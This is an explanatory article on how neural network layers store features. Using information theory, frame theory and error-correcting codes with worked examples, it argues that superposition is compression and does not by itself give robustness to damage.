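# How to tell compression from redundancy in what a neural network stores

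## Two kinds of coding and how features share a layer

Each layer of a neural network turns the input it receives into a list of numbers, called the layer's activations. The list has a fixed length, called the layer's width. When the network processes a photograph, the activations represent properties of the picture, called features, such as the presence of a dog, grass, or a curve that bends to the left. A layer can represent many more features than its list has entries by letting features share entries. This is a form of compression, which means using fewer resources than the uncompressed description needs. A network can also repeat a single feature or spread it over many entries, so that the feature survives when some of them fail. This is redundancy, which means using more resources than the message needs so that a reader can recover it after loss or noise.

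Both arrangements are "distributed", and people use much the same words for both. But superposition, the usual name for features sharing a layer, does not guarantee robustness. When people say that a network is robust because it stores things in superposition, like a hologram or an error-correcting code, they may well be right about the superposition. Robustness also requires the layer to have room beyond what its features already take up, and the features to use that room so that a damaged pattern of activations still resembles the original more than it resembles anything else. Some later part of the network must also exploit that resemblance.

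### Shannon's two problems

The mathematics comes from telegraph and telephone engineering. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) dealt with how to describe a message briefly and how to get it through a channel that corrupts it. Engineers now call the solutions source coding and channel coding.

Source coding removes predictable structure. Suppose a source emits the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A fixed-length code needs two binary digits per letter. Shannon's code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, which averages 1.75 digits. The saving comes entirely from the unequal frequencies. This compression is lossless, since a reader can reconstruct every message exactly. Compression is lossy when a reader can no longer tell some inputs apart or recover them exactly.

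Shannon called the removable part of a message redundancy, and he estimated it at roughly half for ordinary English. One of his tests was to delete letters from a passage and have someone restore them. The structure that makes English compressible also lets a reader repair it, so a compressor that removes this structure also removes the means of repair. In the four-letter code, AAA becomes 000. If the first digit flips, the string becomes 100, which decodes as BA. This single error changes one letter and deletes another, and a reader can't detect it from the received string.

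Channel coding adds structure to a message. The simplest example is the three-fold repetition code, which sends 000 for 0 and 111 for 1 and decodes by majority vote. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay analyzes this code for a channel that flips each digit with probability 10%. The vote fails only if at least two of the three digits flip, which happens about 3% of the time. However, the rate, the number of message bits carried per transmitted symbol, falls to one third. MacKay points out that storage is also a channel, because a disk drive sends a message to the same place at a later time. Three drives with a 10% error rate can act as one drive with a 3% error rate, but this method needs about sixty to reach an error rate low enough for a commercial drive.

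The protection comes from leaving patterns unused. Three binary digits can form eight patterns, and the repetition code uses two of them as codewords, the patterns that stand for a message. Receiving any of the other six reveals an error. If 010 arrives, the decoder replaces it with the nearest codeword, 000.

The margin absorbs more damage when the location of the damage is known. According to Error Correction Zoo's *Repetition code*, n copies can survive n − 1 erasures but correct only (n − 1)/2 errors. With three copies, a decoder can lose any two if it knows which are missing, but it can tolerate only one that is wrong without being flagged. In a neural network, an erasure corresponds to deleting a neuron, and an error corresponds to feeding it a misleading value.

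Repetition is a crude way to reduce errors, because driving them towards zero takes more and more copies, which drives the rate towards zero as well. Shannon proved that other codes can avoid this. Every noisy channel of the kind he studied has a capacity, and at any rate below it there are codes that make errors as rare as one likes. Parity-check codes, which add digits computed from the whole message, do much better than plain copying, though they still have to leave patterns unused.

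### Features as directions

Researchers commonly treat a layer's activations as a vector h with m coordinates, where m is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. In this picture, each of the d features has a direction in that space, and h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. In symbols, h = Wf, where f lists the d feature values and the columns of the matrix W are the directions. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words, gave an early example of features as directions. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The ratio d/m is the number of features per dimension.

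A decoder is anything that reads the features back from h. It may be a linear map, which takes weighted sums of the coordinates, or it may also apply a nonlinearity to those sums, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It may instead be an optimisation procedure that searches for the smallest set of features that would explain h.

If d is no larger than m, all the directions can be perpendicular, and a decoder can read each feature without picking up any of the others. If d exceeds m, some directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input, an error called interference. The harm from interference depends on sparsity, the condition that only a few features, k out of d, are active on any one input. For example, most photographs contain neither a dog nor a trombone, and very few contain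 both.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to pass synthetic features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and dense data, the network kept the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network began to represent more of them along overlapping directions, at first in antipodal pairs, where one direction is the negative of the other. A version without the ReLU kept five features at every sparsity level.

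*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition this way: a layer of dimension n may linearly represent many more than n features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder read back every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. The recovery condition matters because a plane can contain a thousand directions even if no decoder can read back a feature from each. Superposition here means representing features along overlapping directions so that a decoder can read back more of them than the layer has dimensions.

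A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated features, does not prove that a layer is compressing features. Shi and colleagues take two features on two neurons, one each, and rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and the layer has compressed nothing. Researchers don't know a trained network's feature directions in advance, so they estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to reconstruct the activations as sparse sums of learned directions.

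### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition, which has two features and one neuron. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The encoder is W = [1, −1], so the neuron's value is h = f₁ − f₂. One decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The other uses the best linear estimate, which for f₁ is p + h/2.

| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU decoder returns | Linear estimate of f₁ |
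|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + ½ |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − ½ |
| both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |

The ReLU decoder is exact in the first three rows. It fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and leave the same activation as when neither is active. No decoder could separate those two cases, so the compression is lossy. But both features are active with probability only p². If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, the code fails on one input in ten thousand, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature.

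The linear decoder does far worse. When only the second feature is active, it estimates the first at about minus one half, so a single active feature is enough to cause interference. The linear estimate never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however sparse they are. Together that is at most one feature's worth of variance, so a linear decoder explains no more by sharing the neuron than by storing one feature perfectly and filling in the average for the other. This agrees with a general result Elhage and colleagues draw on, that a purely linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

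With the ReLU, sharing does pay. Giving the neuron to the first feature and always reporting the second as absent has an expected squared error of p. The shared code has 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one half. (The comparison flatters sharing a little. If the dedicated code reports the average p for the missing feature instead of zero, the break-even point drops to one third.)

The two features can share a neuron because they seldom occur together. Using this regularity in the input is source coding in Shannon's sense, with the rare coincidence corresponding to the rare letter, except that Shannon's code gives the rare letter a longer codeword and this one doesn't represent the coincidence at all. The scheme has no channel coding. Deleting the neuron removes both features. If h is pushed down by one unit while the first feature is active, it decodes to an empty input, and if it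 is pushed down by two, it decodes to the second feature. All three values of h already stand for something, so none is available to signal damage.

### Why protection and capacity compete

Three neurons can store one feature in triplicate, and a decoder that knows which neurons have failed can still recover it after any two fail. They can also store three features, one per neuron, in which case each failure loses one feature. If they store six features in antipodal pairs, each failure loses two.

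The competition depends on limited precision as well as limited width. If a neuron could take any real value and a decoder could read it perfectly, one neuron could hold any number of messages and there would be no competition. Shi and colleagues consider the realistic case, where each of m coordinates lies between −R and R and a decoder can only distinguish values at least δ apart. The layer then has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable patterns, which the next section converts to bits. Each pattern can either represent a combination of features or stay empty as part of the margin around another pattern, but not both.

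In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes composition from superposition, both of which people call distributed. In composition, independent features such as colour and shape combine freely. They need a pattern for every combination, which quickly uses up the fixed stock of patterns. When most combinations are rare, many patterns are rarely used, and superposition uses them to represent further features. A protective code would deliberately leave some of them unused. These two uses conflict only when the layer is close to full, and a wide layer with few features to represent may have room for both. Knowing that a network uses superposition is therefore not enough to determine its damage tolerance, meaning how well a decoder can still read what the network stores after someone removes units or weights.

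Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, put the trade in terms of dropout, a training method that randomly silences a fraction D of the neurons in each layer. A dense code with no redundancy loses that fraction of its information at every layer, so a capacity C shrinks to about C(1 − D)^N after N layers. A redundant code can carry about C(1 − D) through all of them. With a fifth of the neurons silenced and five layers, that is 33% of the original capacity against 80%. The redundant code has to give up a fifth of the capacity from the start to get this, and without dropout that fifth would be a plain loss. The formulas describe idealised codes. The authors also trained an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its own input, under dropout, and found that after training its information did not decay exponentially from layer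 to layer. (They call the redundant code "polysemantic", a word that elsewhere describes single neurons.)

Communication engineers use the two kinds of coding one after the other. In LibreTexts' *Repetition Codes*, a source coder first shortens the message, then a channel coder turns each remaining bit into three. A thousand letters from Shannon's four-letter source take 1,750 digits after compression and 5,250 after repetition, whereas tripling the uncompressed message would take 6,000. Shannon noted that the redundancy already in a message also helps against noise. Telegraphy left most of the redundancy of English in the signal, so a reader could restore a sizable fraction of wrong letters from the context. But that redundancy was not designed for telegraph noise, and Shannon insisted that added redundancy has to suit the particular noise. Three copies of a digit help when errors strike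 at random, but if the copies sit side by side, a single fault that wipes out three neighbouring digits can destroy them all.

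## Decide what is being counted: features, dimensions, neurons or bits

The same layer can look compressed or redundant, depending on what is counted. Olah's note in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "dense" code that represents coloured shapes with four neurons, just as four bits can represent 16 numbers. If there are 16 coloured shapes, the code holds four per neuron, which looks like compression. It has no redundancy in Shannon's sense, because each of the 16 patterns stands for a different coloured shape, and flipping one neuron turns one shape into another. It can still look redundant because each shape is spread across all four neurons, and people associate spreading with redundancy.

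People who call superposition compression are usually counting features per dimension (d/m), while people who call a distributed code redundant are usually counting neurons per feature (s). The average neuron takes part in s × d/m features. In a layer with 100,000 features and 4,096 neurons, features that use 100 neurons each put about 2,400 features on every neuron, on average. Spreading features over more neurons makes each feature depend less on any one neuron, but each neuron that fails then disturbs more features.

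Bits per dimension is the rate in Shannon's sense, the count that shows whether a layer has room to spare. Bits per weight measures how much training has stored permanently in the network's parameters, whereas a layer's activations hold information about one input. Using less of one unit can require more of another. Representing 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions reduces the layer's width, but a linear map that reads them all back has about 410 million weights.

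The ratio d/m is a poor guide even to how much the directions overlap. The post *how much superposition is there* calculates the largest overlap that each random direction has with any other. By this measure, ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions overlap less than 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, although there are over a billion features per dimension in the first case and 130 in the second.

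### Bits needed and bits available

Finite precision limits a layer to (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable patterns, where R bounds each coordinate and δ is the decoder's resolution. Taking the logarithm gives the number of bits the layer can carry:

log₂(distinguishable patterns) ≤ m log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

With two distinguishable values per coordinate, the capacity is one bit per dimension. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula. Shi and colleagues point out that rearranging the feature directions does not increase the count, so superposition can only make better use of existing capacity, not add to it.

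The message encodes which of the d features are active and how strongly. There are (d choose k) possible sets of k active features, so naming one takes log₂(d choose k) bits if all sets are equally likely. When k is much smaller than d, this grows roughly as k log₂(d/k). If each magnitude takes b bits, the magnitudes add another bk bits.

When the limit is random noise rather than a fixed step size, Shannon's formula for Gaussian noise gives ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per dimension, where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. In a network, "noise" has to include rounding and any other activity the decoder can't account for. *Support Recovery of Sparse Signals* (Jin, Kim and Rao, 2010) analyzes recovering an active set from noisy measurements as a channel-coding problem in which several senders share one channel. That analysis justifies comparing the bits a set of features needs with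 the bits a layer carries.

### One layer at two loads

If a layer has d = 100,000 features and m = 4,096 dimensions, with 4 bits for each magnitude and an assumed signal-to-noise ratio of 1, it carries half a bit per dimension, or 2,048 bits.

| | 50 active features | 500 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Bits to name the active set | 616 | 4,536 |
| Bits for the magnitudes | 200 | 2,000 |
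| Total bits needed | 816 | 6,536 |
| Bits the layer carries | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Share of capacity needed | 40% | 319% |

With 50 active features, the layer holds 24 features per dimension and has more than 1,200 bits to spare. It reaches capacity at about 137 active features and is far over capacity at 500, though d/m is unchanged. Adding rarely active features takes far fewer bits than increasing the number active at once. A tenfold increase in d, to a million features, adds only 166 bits at k = 50, while a tenfold increase in k adds 5,720.

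The baseline matters as much as the unit. Storing each of this layer's activations as a 16-bit number takes 65,536 bits, about 80 times the 816 bits in the message. The layer therefore represents 24 features per dimension but uses about 80 bits of storage for each bit of the message, so it is accurate to call it compressed in its use of dimensions and redundant in its use of bits.

The weakest assumption here is the signal-to-noise ratio. Experiments that encode text in a single vector provide some evidence on realistic values. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept a language model fixed and searched for one input vector that would make it reproduce a given passage. They measured, in bits, how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose input vectors have 4,096 dimensions, the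 average was 4,866 bits for passages from books, about 7% of the 65,536-bit ceiling.

That experiment accepted 99% accuracy, which is too low. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors cluster on the first two tokens (words or word fragments), after which the model generates the wrong text. When perfect reproduction was required, the same model still recovered 1,438 tokens on average, or about 4,391 bits. That is 1.1 bits per dimension, roughly twice the assumed half bit but still too little for 500 active features. The figure also depends on the decoder. When Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them, capacity rose with the number of layers kept. An optimiser had also fitted each vector to its passage, so ordinary activations may well carry less.

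For an estimate of the bits needed in a real layer, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, looked at a sparse autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. It uses 25,000 learned features, 65 of them active on a typical token. At 7 bits per magnitude, listing the active features takes 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) ≈ 1,405 bits, against 5,376 for sending the 768 activations at the same precision. The list also specifies an order, which carries no information. Counting unordered sets instead gives about 1,100 bits, or 1.4 per dimension. GPT-2 therefore has nearly the same number of features per dimension as the worked layer, 33 against 24, but seven times the load in bits. (The comparison isn't quite fair to the raw activations, since the autoencoder explains only 93% of their variance.)

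These totals are upper estimates, because features that tend to occur together take fewer bits to identify. They also depend on the chosen dictionary of features, since d and k trade off. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, if the true features occur in sufficiently rich combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input perfectly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. Dropping one feature from the example layer's dictionary would barely change d/m, but on some input k would rise from 50 to 100 and the total from 816 bits to about 1,536.

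### Is superposition lossy?

Superposition is often described as lossy compression, as in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). That paper measures superposition by comparing a layer's width with an entropy-based count of the interference-free channels its features would need. A count above the width means that the features can't each have their own channel, but it doesn't necessarily mean that information is lost.

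An example from Shi and colleagues shows the difference. They place three feature directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other and allow only nonnegative feature values. A linear readout that projects onto each direction gives that feature's value minus half the value of each other active feature. The table also includes this readout followed by a ReLU, and a decoder that searches for the nonnegative feature values with the smallest total that produce the observed activation.

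| Active features | Linear readout | With ReLU | Smallest-total search |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| one | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| two | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If at most one feature is active at a time, the ReLU decoder loses nothing. If two can be active, it returns values half as large as they should be, but the search still recovers the correct values exactly, so the layer does contain the information. The encoding itself becomes lossy only when all three can be equally active, because their directions then cancel, as they did for the antipodal pair.

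Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, extends this to large layers. With suitable directions, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover every input exactly when at most k of the d features are active. The decoder finds the feature vector consistent with the activations that has the smallest sum of absolute values. Superposition can therefore be lossless, at least when precision is unlimited.

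A single fixed linear readout is a much weaker decoder. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that the width it needs grows nearly as k² if every feature must be recovered to within a fixed error on every k-sparse input. Suppose k active features each interfere slightly with the same readout. In the worst case, the interference all has the same sign and adds up, so each feature's overlap with the readout direction has to be smaller than about ε/k, where ε is the permitted error. Random directions in m dimensions have typical overlaps of about 1/√m, so m has to grow as k²/ε². Garg and colleagues also show that letting the readout directions differ from the feature directions doesn't avoid this growth. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid it either, because detecting a feature that way still amounts to thresholding a linear readout.

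For the worked layer the worst-case guarantee is useless. With ε = ½ and k = 50, the random construction in their proof calls for about 460,000 dimensions, more than four times the number of features, and at that width each feature could simply have its own. (The lower bound is a statement about growth with an unspecified constant, so it gives no figure for this layer.)

Interference is much smaller on typical inputs than in the worst case, because terms with random signs mostly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that for any fixed set of k active features, a linear readout through random directions succeeds with high probability at a width of order k log d. At k = 50, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 6,700 dimensions to keep every error below one half with 99% probability. The formula is conservative. In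 the actual 4,096 dimensions, 50 features of strength 1 produce interference of about √(50/4,096) = 0.11 on a typical readout. A Gaussian estimate suggests that a detection threshold of 0.6 would identify the whole active set correctly on about 99% of inputs if there were no noise. An adversary who picked the 50 features that interfere most with one readout could push it to about 2.8 while its own feature was absent.

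A feature's strength is harder to store than its presence. The post *some costs of superposition* argues that interference limits how finely a readout can distinguish strengths, so heavily loaded layers store values that are closer to on or off. With a typical overlap of 1/√m, the number of distinguishable levels is about √(m/k), which is 9 at k = 50 and 3 at k = 500. The post's original formula would give less than one level for the layer in the worked example, but as a commenter pointed out, it treats a bound on the worst overlap as typical. Even nine levels are only a little over 3 bits, so a linear readout would fall short of the 4 bits assumed for each magnitude even if the layer had plenty of total capacity.

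Whether superposition loses information depends on which inputs occur, how precisely the layer represents its activations, and which decoder is used. The overload at 500 active features comes from limited precision rather than geometry, because the same 4,096 dimensions could in principle carry all 6,536 bits at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8.

### Spare bits don't protect anything by themselves

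The layer with 50 active features isn't necessarily robust, even though it has 60% of its capacity to spare. Spare capacity only means that a good code could exist. Suppose two features in that layer have directions with an overlap of 0.99. Two inputs that differ only in which of these features is active then produce activations just 0.14 apart. With noise as strong as the signal, even an ideal decoder that knows everything else about the input would mistake one for the other about a quarter of the time. The 1,200 spare bits don't prevent this, because unused patterns elsewhere don't move these two activations further apart.

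Whole patterns of features have to be separated, not only pairs of directions. Two patterns with k active features each (k-sparse patterns) can differ in up to 2k places. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives conditions under which no set of 2k directions is linearly dependent, so no two k-sparse patterns can give the same activation. A stronger form of the condition keeps the activations apart by at least a fixed multiple of the difference between the patterns, so a small error in the activation can correspond only to a small error in the features. Under a further condition, and without noise, a greedy decoder that adds one feature at a time recovers every k-sparse pattern in k steps.

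The decoder matters just as much when there is noise. In the earlier example of on-or-off features with random directions, noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 disturbs each readout about as much as the interference does. By the same Gaussian estimate, the linear readout now makes between one and two mistakes on a typical input even with the best threshold, although identifying the active set takes only 616 of the 2,048 available bits. With the same layer, a decoder that found the active features and subtracted their contributions could remove much of the interference, using capacity that the linear readout leaves unused. If it removed all the interference, it would make mistakes on only about 1% of inputs.

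Features may be harder to recover from trained directions than from random ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 released decoder matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders. In each one, as more features became active, at least one could no longer be recovered reliably with any linear readout and threshold, and this happened with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in a random code of the same shape. These are worst cases, and they concern estimated dictionaries rather than the networks' true features. Still, autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of the same model were close to random codes, which suggests that the difference comes from what the model learned. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) derives a related result, that imperfect decoders can do more damage when the features active together have correlated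 directions.

The cramming experiments include one example of the margin shrinking. Tarasov and colleagues added a 1,000-token passage to a Llama vector one token at a time and mapped which nearby vectors would still reproduce the text. In the two-dimensional slice they plotted, the region of near-perfect reconstruction shrank as the text grew longer.

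## Why the same matrix is called both compressive and redundant

Some of the confusion between compression and redundancy comes from the mathematics. In h = Wf, the matrix W has m rows and d columns, and it turns a long list of d feature values into a short list of m activations. Its transpose, which swaps rows and columns, turns m numbers into d. The same vectors can therefore be used to compress a list by shortening it or to protect a list by lengthening it. *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (Haikin, Gavish and colleagues, 2021) covers both uses and calls the ratio d/m "frame redundancy", the usual term in its field. Interpretability researchers call the same ratio features per dimension.

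### Three vectors in a plane

A frame is a set of vectors that spans a space, usually with more vectors than the space has dimensions. A small example has three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Goyal, Kovačević and Kelner (2001), in *Quantized Frame Expansions with Erasures*, used these vectors to send pairs of numbers over a network that sometimes loses packets. The sender treats each pair as a point in the plane, takes its inner product with each vector, and sends the three resulting coefficients in three packets. The point (4, 2√3), for example, gives 4, 1 and −5. The coefficients always add to zero because the vectors do, so if the 1 goes missing, the receiver can work it out from the 4 and the −5.

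A wrong coefficient is harder to fix than a missing one. If the 1 arrives as a 3, the three coefficients sum to 2 instead of 0, so the receiver can tell that there is an error. But an error of 2 in any of the three would give the same sum, so the receiver can't tell which one to correct.

Goyal and colleagues compared this scheme with a standard one that sends the two numbers as they are and adds a parity packet, which records where their bits differ. Both schemes round to eight bits. For random numbers with a variance of 1, the mean squared errors are:

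| Packets received | Two numbers and parity | 120-degree frame |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.000088 | 0.000058 |
| any two | 0.000088 | 0.00012 |
| only the first or only the second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only the third | 1 | 0.5 |

When all three packets arrive, the parity packet is useless, but the frame averages out some of the rounding error, dividing it by 3/2, the frame's ratio d/m. When only two arrive, the frame does worse than the parity scheme, because the two remaining vectors aren't perpendicular and reconstructing the point from them multiplies the rounding error by 4/3.

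When the same three vectors are used as feature directions, they compress three feature values into two dimensions, and equal activity in all three features cancels out. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the resulting ambiguity with colours. If the features are amounts of red, green and blue, a dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔) land on the same point in the plane, because they differ by ⅔ in every feature. Allowing at most two of the three features to be active at once removes the ambiguity, but it also rules out colours that use all three, such as salmon and white.

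The protection and the loss both occur because the three vectors add up to zero. The expansion's output never moves in the direction (1, 1, 1), so any movement in that direction reveals damage. The compression erases any movement of its input in that same direction. More generally, expanding m numbers into d leaves d − m directions unused, and compressing with the same matrix erases exactly those directions. A larger d/m therefore leaves more room for protection when expanding and discards more when compressing.

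"Redundant" also has a second meaning. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write that frames suit the study of superposition because they allow redundant representations of data. This is true in the sense that many different lists of feature values give the same point h. This redundancy makes h ambiguous rather than providing a spare copy of anything, so a decoder needs sparsity to recover the features.

The two uses favour similar arrangements of vectors. Haikin and colleagues look at cases where only k of the d vectors matter, either because only k coefficients reach the receiver or because only k inputs are active. In both cases, noise does less harm if the k vectors are close to perpendicular. With two of the three vectors at 120 degrees, noise grows by a factor of 4/3 both when a receiver reconstructs a point from two coefficients and when a decoder, given which two features are active, recovers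 their values. But reconstructing an expanded signal requires k to be at least m, while reading a compressed one requires k to be at most m. Haikin and colleagues list neural networks in the second group, along with compressed sensing.

Even for expansions, d/m is a crude measure of protection. *A Quantitative Notion of Redundancy for Finite Frames* (Bodmann, Casazza and Kutyniok, 2009) compares two ways of sending two numbers as four coefficients. One sends the first number three times and the second once, and the other sends each number twice. In both schemes d/m is 2, but only the second scheme lets the receiver recover both numbers after losing any one coefficient.

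Their alternative looks at each direction in the space, adds up the squared lengths of the frame vectors' projections onto it, and takes the smallest total. This gives 1 for the lopsided scheme and 2 for the balanced one. Rounding the result down and subtracting one gives a number of coefficients that the scheme can always afford to lose. (The guarantee is conservative. The 120-degree frame scores 3/2, which guarantees no losses at all, although it survives any single one.)

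The balanced scheme would be terrible as a set of feature directions because two features would share each direction. Even if only one feature were active at a time, no decoder could tell which of the two it was. So a matrix that works well for expansion may be useless for compression.

Random losses are easier to survive than worst-case ones. In *Frame expansions with erasures*, Vershynin proved that for any frame whose unit vectors cover all directions evenly, a receiver can approximately reconstruct n numbers from on the order of n log n randomly chosen coefficients. This number doesn't depend on how many coefficients were sent, so if the sender sends enough, most can be lost in transmission. If the sender just repeats each number, the log n factor is necessary because the receiver has to collect at least one copy of every number. A large random frame can do without it.

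### The Hamming code

Checking that three coefficients add up to zero amounts to multiplying them by a matrix with one row, [1 1 1]. Its columns are identical, which is why the check detects a wrong coefficient but can't locate it. The Hamming code, a classic error-correcting code for binary messages, uses a check matrix with seven different columns, the numbers 1 to 7 in binary:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
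|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twos | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ones | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying a seven-bit string by this matrix means adding the columns at the positions where the string has a 1, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. A string whose only 1 is at position 5 gives 101, which is 5 in binary.

The matrix therefore compresses any seven-bit string with at most one 1 into three bits, without loss. There are eight such strings and eight possible outputs, so every output represents a different string and the compressed form has no protection against errors. If an error changes 101 to 100, the output indicates position 4 instead of position 5. The scheme also relies on sparsity, since a string with 1s at positions 1 and 2 gives 011, the same output as a single 1 at position 3.

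The same matrix also defines a code. Its codewords are the 16 seven-bit strings that the matrix turns into 000, and each holds four message bits and three check bits. To send 1011, the sender puts these bits at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 then have to be 0, 1 and 0, so the codeword is 0110011. If the channel flips the fifth bit, the receiver gets 0110111. Multiplying this by the matrix gives 101, which is binary for 5, so the receiver flips bit 5 back.

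The matrix turns seven bits into three in both uses. In the compression scheme, those seven bits contain the message. In the code, the three-bit result, which engineers call the syndrome, depends only on the error, because the codeword contributes 000. The code's redundancy comes from the three check bits, which the sender added before the receiver multiplied by the matrix.

### Features in the place of errors

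Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, studied the same arrangement with real numbers. A sender has a message u of p numbers and uses a matrix A to turn it into a longer list of d numbers, Au. The channel adds an error vector e, which is zero except at k positions, where it can be arbitrarily large. The receiver gets y = Au + e and multiplies it by a check matrix W with m = d − p rows, chosen so that WA = 0. The message drops out:

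h = Wy = W(Au + e) = We

This is h = Wf with errors in place of features. The receiver has to recover a sparse list of d numbers from only m sums, as a decoder does when it reads features from a layer.

For example, if the three vectors at 120 degrees are the columns of a check matrix, the matrix maps (t, t, t) to zero for any number t, so the code it defines sends one number three times. If 5, 5, 5 arrives as 5, 5, 7, the receiver computes h = 2w₃, and the sparsest explanation is an error of 2 in the third number. This is the three-fold repetition code with its majority vote. "All three features equally active" is one of its codewords, so the matrix maps it to zero, just as it does "no features active".

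A matrix of feature directions defines an error-correcting code whose codewords are the combinations of features that cancel out in the layer. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the code would have room for a message of 95,904 numbers, and 4,096 checks would protect it. The network never sends such a message. Its activations correspond to the syndrome, which the receiver in Candes and Tao's setting computes without any further noise.

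Searching directly for the sparsest error is impractical for large d. Candes and Tao instead minimise the sum of the absolute values of the error's entries, as in compressed sensing. Linear programming, a standard method for optimisation under linear constraints, does this efficiently. They proved that this method recovers the exact message if W nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

In their experiments with random matrices, the method worked with up to about 17% of the entries corrupted when the sender doubled the length of the message, and up to about 34% when the sender quadrupled it. Their proof guaranteed far less, about 0.02% and 0.04%. Adding redundancy to the code makes the corresponding feature layer less compressed. Doubling the length corresponds to two features per dimension, with 17% of all features active, and quadrupling it to 4/3 features per dimension, with 34%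 active.

*LDPC Codes for Compressed Sensing* (Dimakis, Smarandache and Vontobel, 2012) connects binary codes to measurements with real numbers. Suppose a check matrix of zeros and ones lets a linear-programming decoder correct any k flipped bits. The paper proves that the same matrix, with its entries treated as ordinary numbers, also lets Candes and Tao's method recover every real vector with at most k nonzero entries. The proof converts any vector that would make Candes and Tao's method fail into one that would make the binary decoder fail.

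Dimakis and colleagues proved that a good check matrix for a binary code is also a good measurement matrix, but they left the converse open. People who argue from superposition to error correction often need something like the converse, because they start from a layer whose features a decoder can read and conclude that the layer is a good code. Even the converse wouldn't be enough, because the features would still correspond to the errors.

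### Codes made of sparse sums

In another kind of code, the features do correspond to the message. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size, Reliable at Rates* (Barron and Joseph, 2010) introduced sparse superposition codes for channels with Gaussian noise. The sender and receiver share a dictionary of random columns, divided into sections. The sender represents a message by choosing one column from each section, and transmits the sum of those columns as the codeword. The receiver gets the codeword plus noise and looks for the selection whose sum is closest to the received signal. Barron and Joseph proved that this search can make errors very rare at any rate below the channel's capacity.

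The codeword is h = Wf, with one active feature in each section. An example in *Sparse Regression Codes* (Venkataramanan, Tatikonda and Barron, 2019) has 1,024 sections of 512 columns each, so the dictionary has 524,288 columns. Choosing one of 512 columns takes 9 bits, so the message has 9,216 bits. *Sparse Regression Codes* reports tests of codewords with between 5,100 and 7,700 dimensions at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, where the channel can carry 2 bits per dimension. The table adds a shorter codeword for comparison.

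| Dimensions | Columns per dimension | Bits per dimension | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,700 | 68 | 1.20 | 60% |
| 5,100 | 103 | 1.81 | 90% |
| 4,096 | 128 | 2.25 | 113% |

At 5,100 dimensions the code has 103 columns per dimension and still leaves room to correct errors, but at 4,096 dimensions no decoder could be reliable. All three rows have many columns per dimension, but only the last has a rate above capacity.

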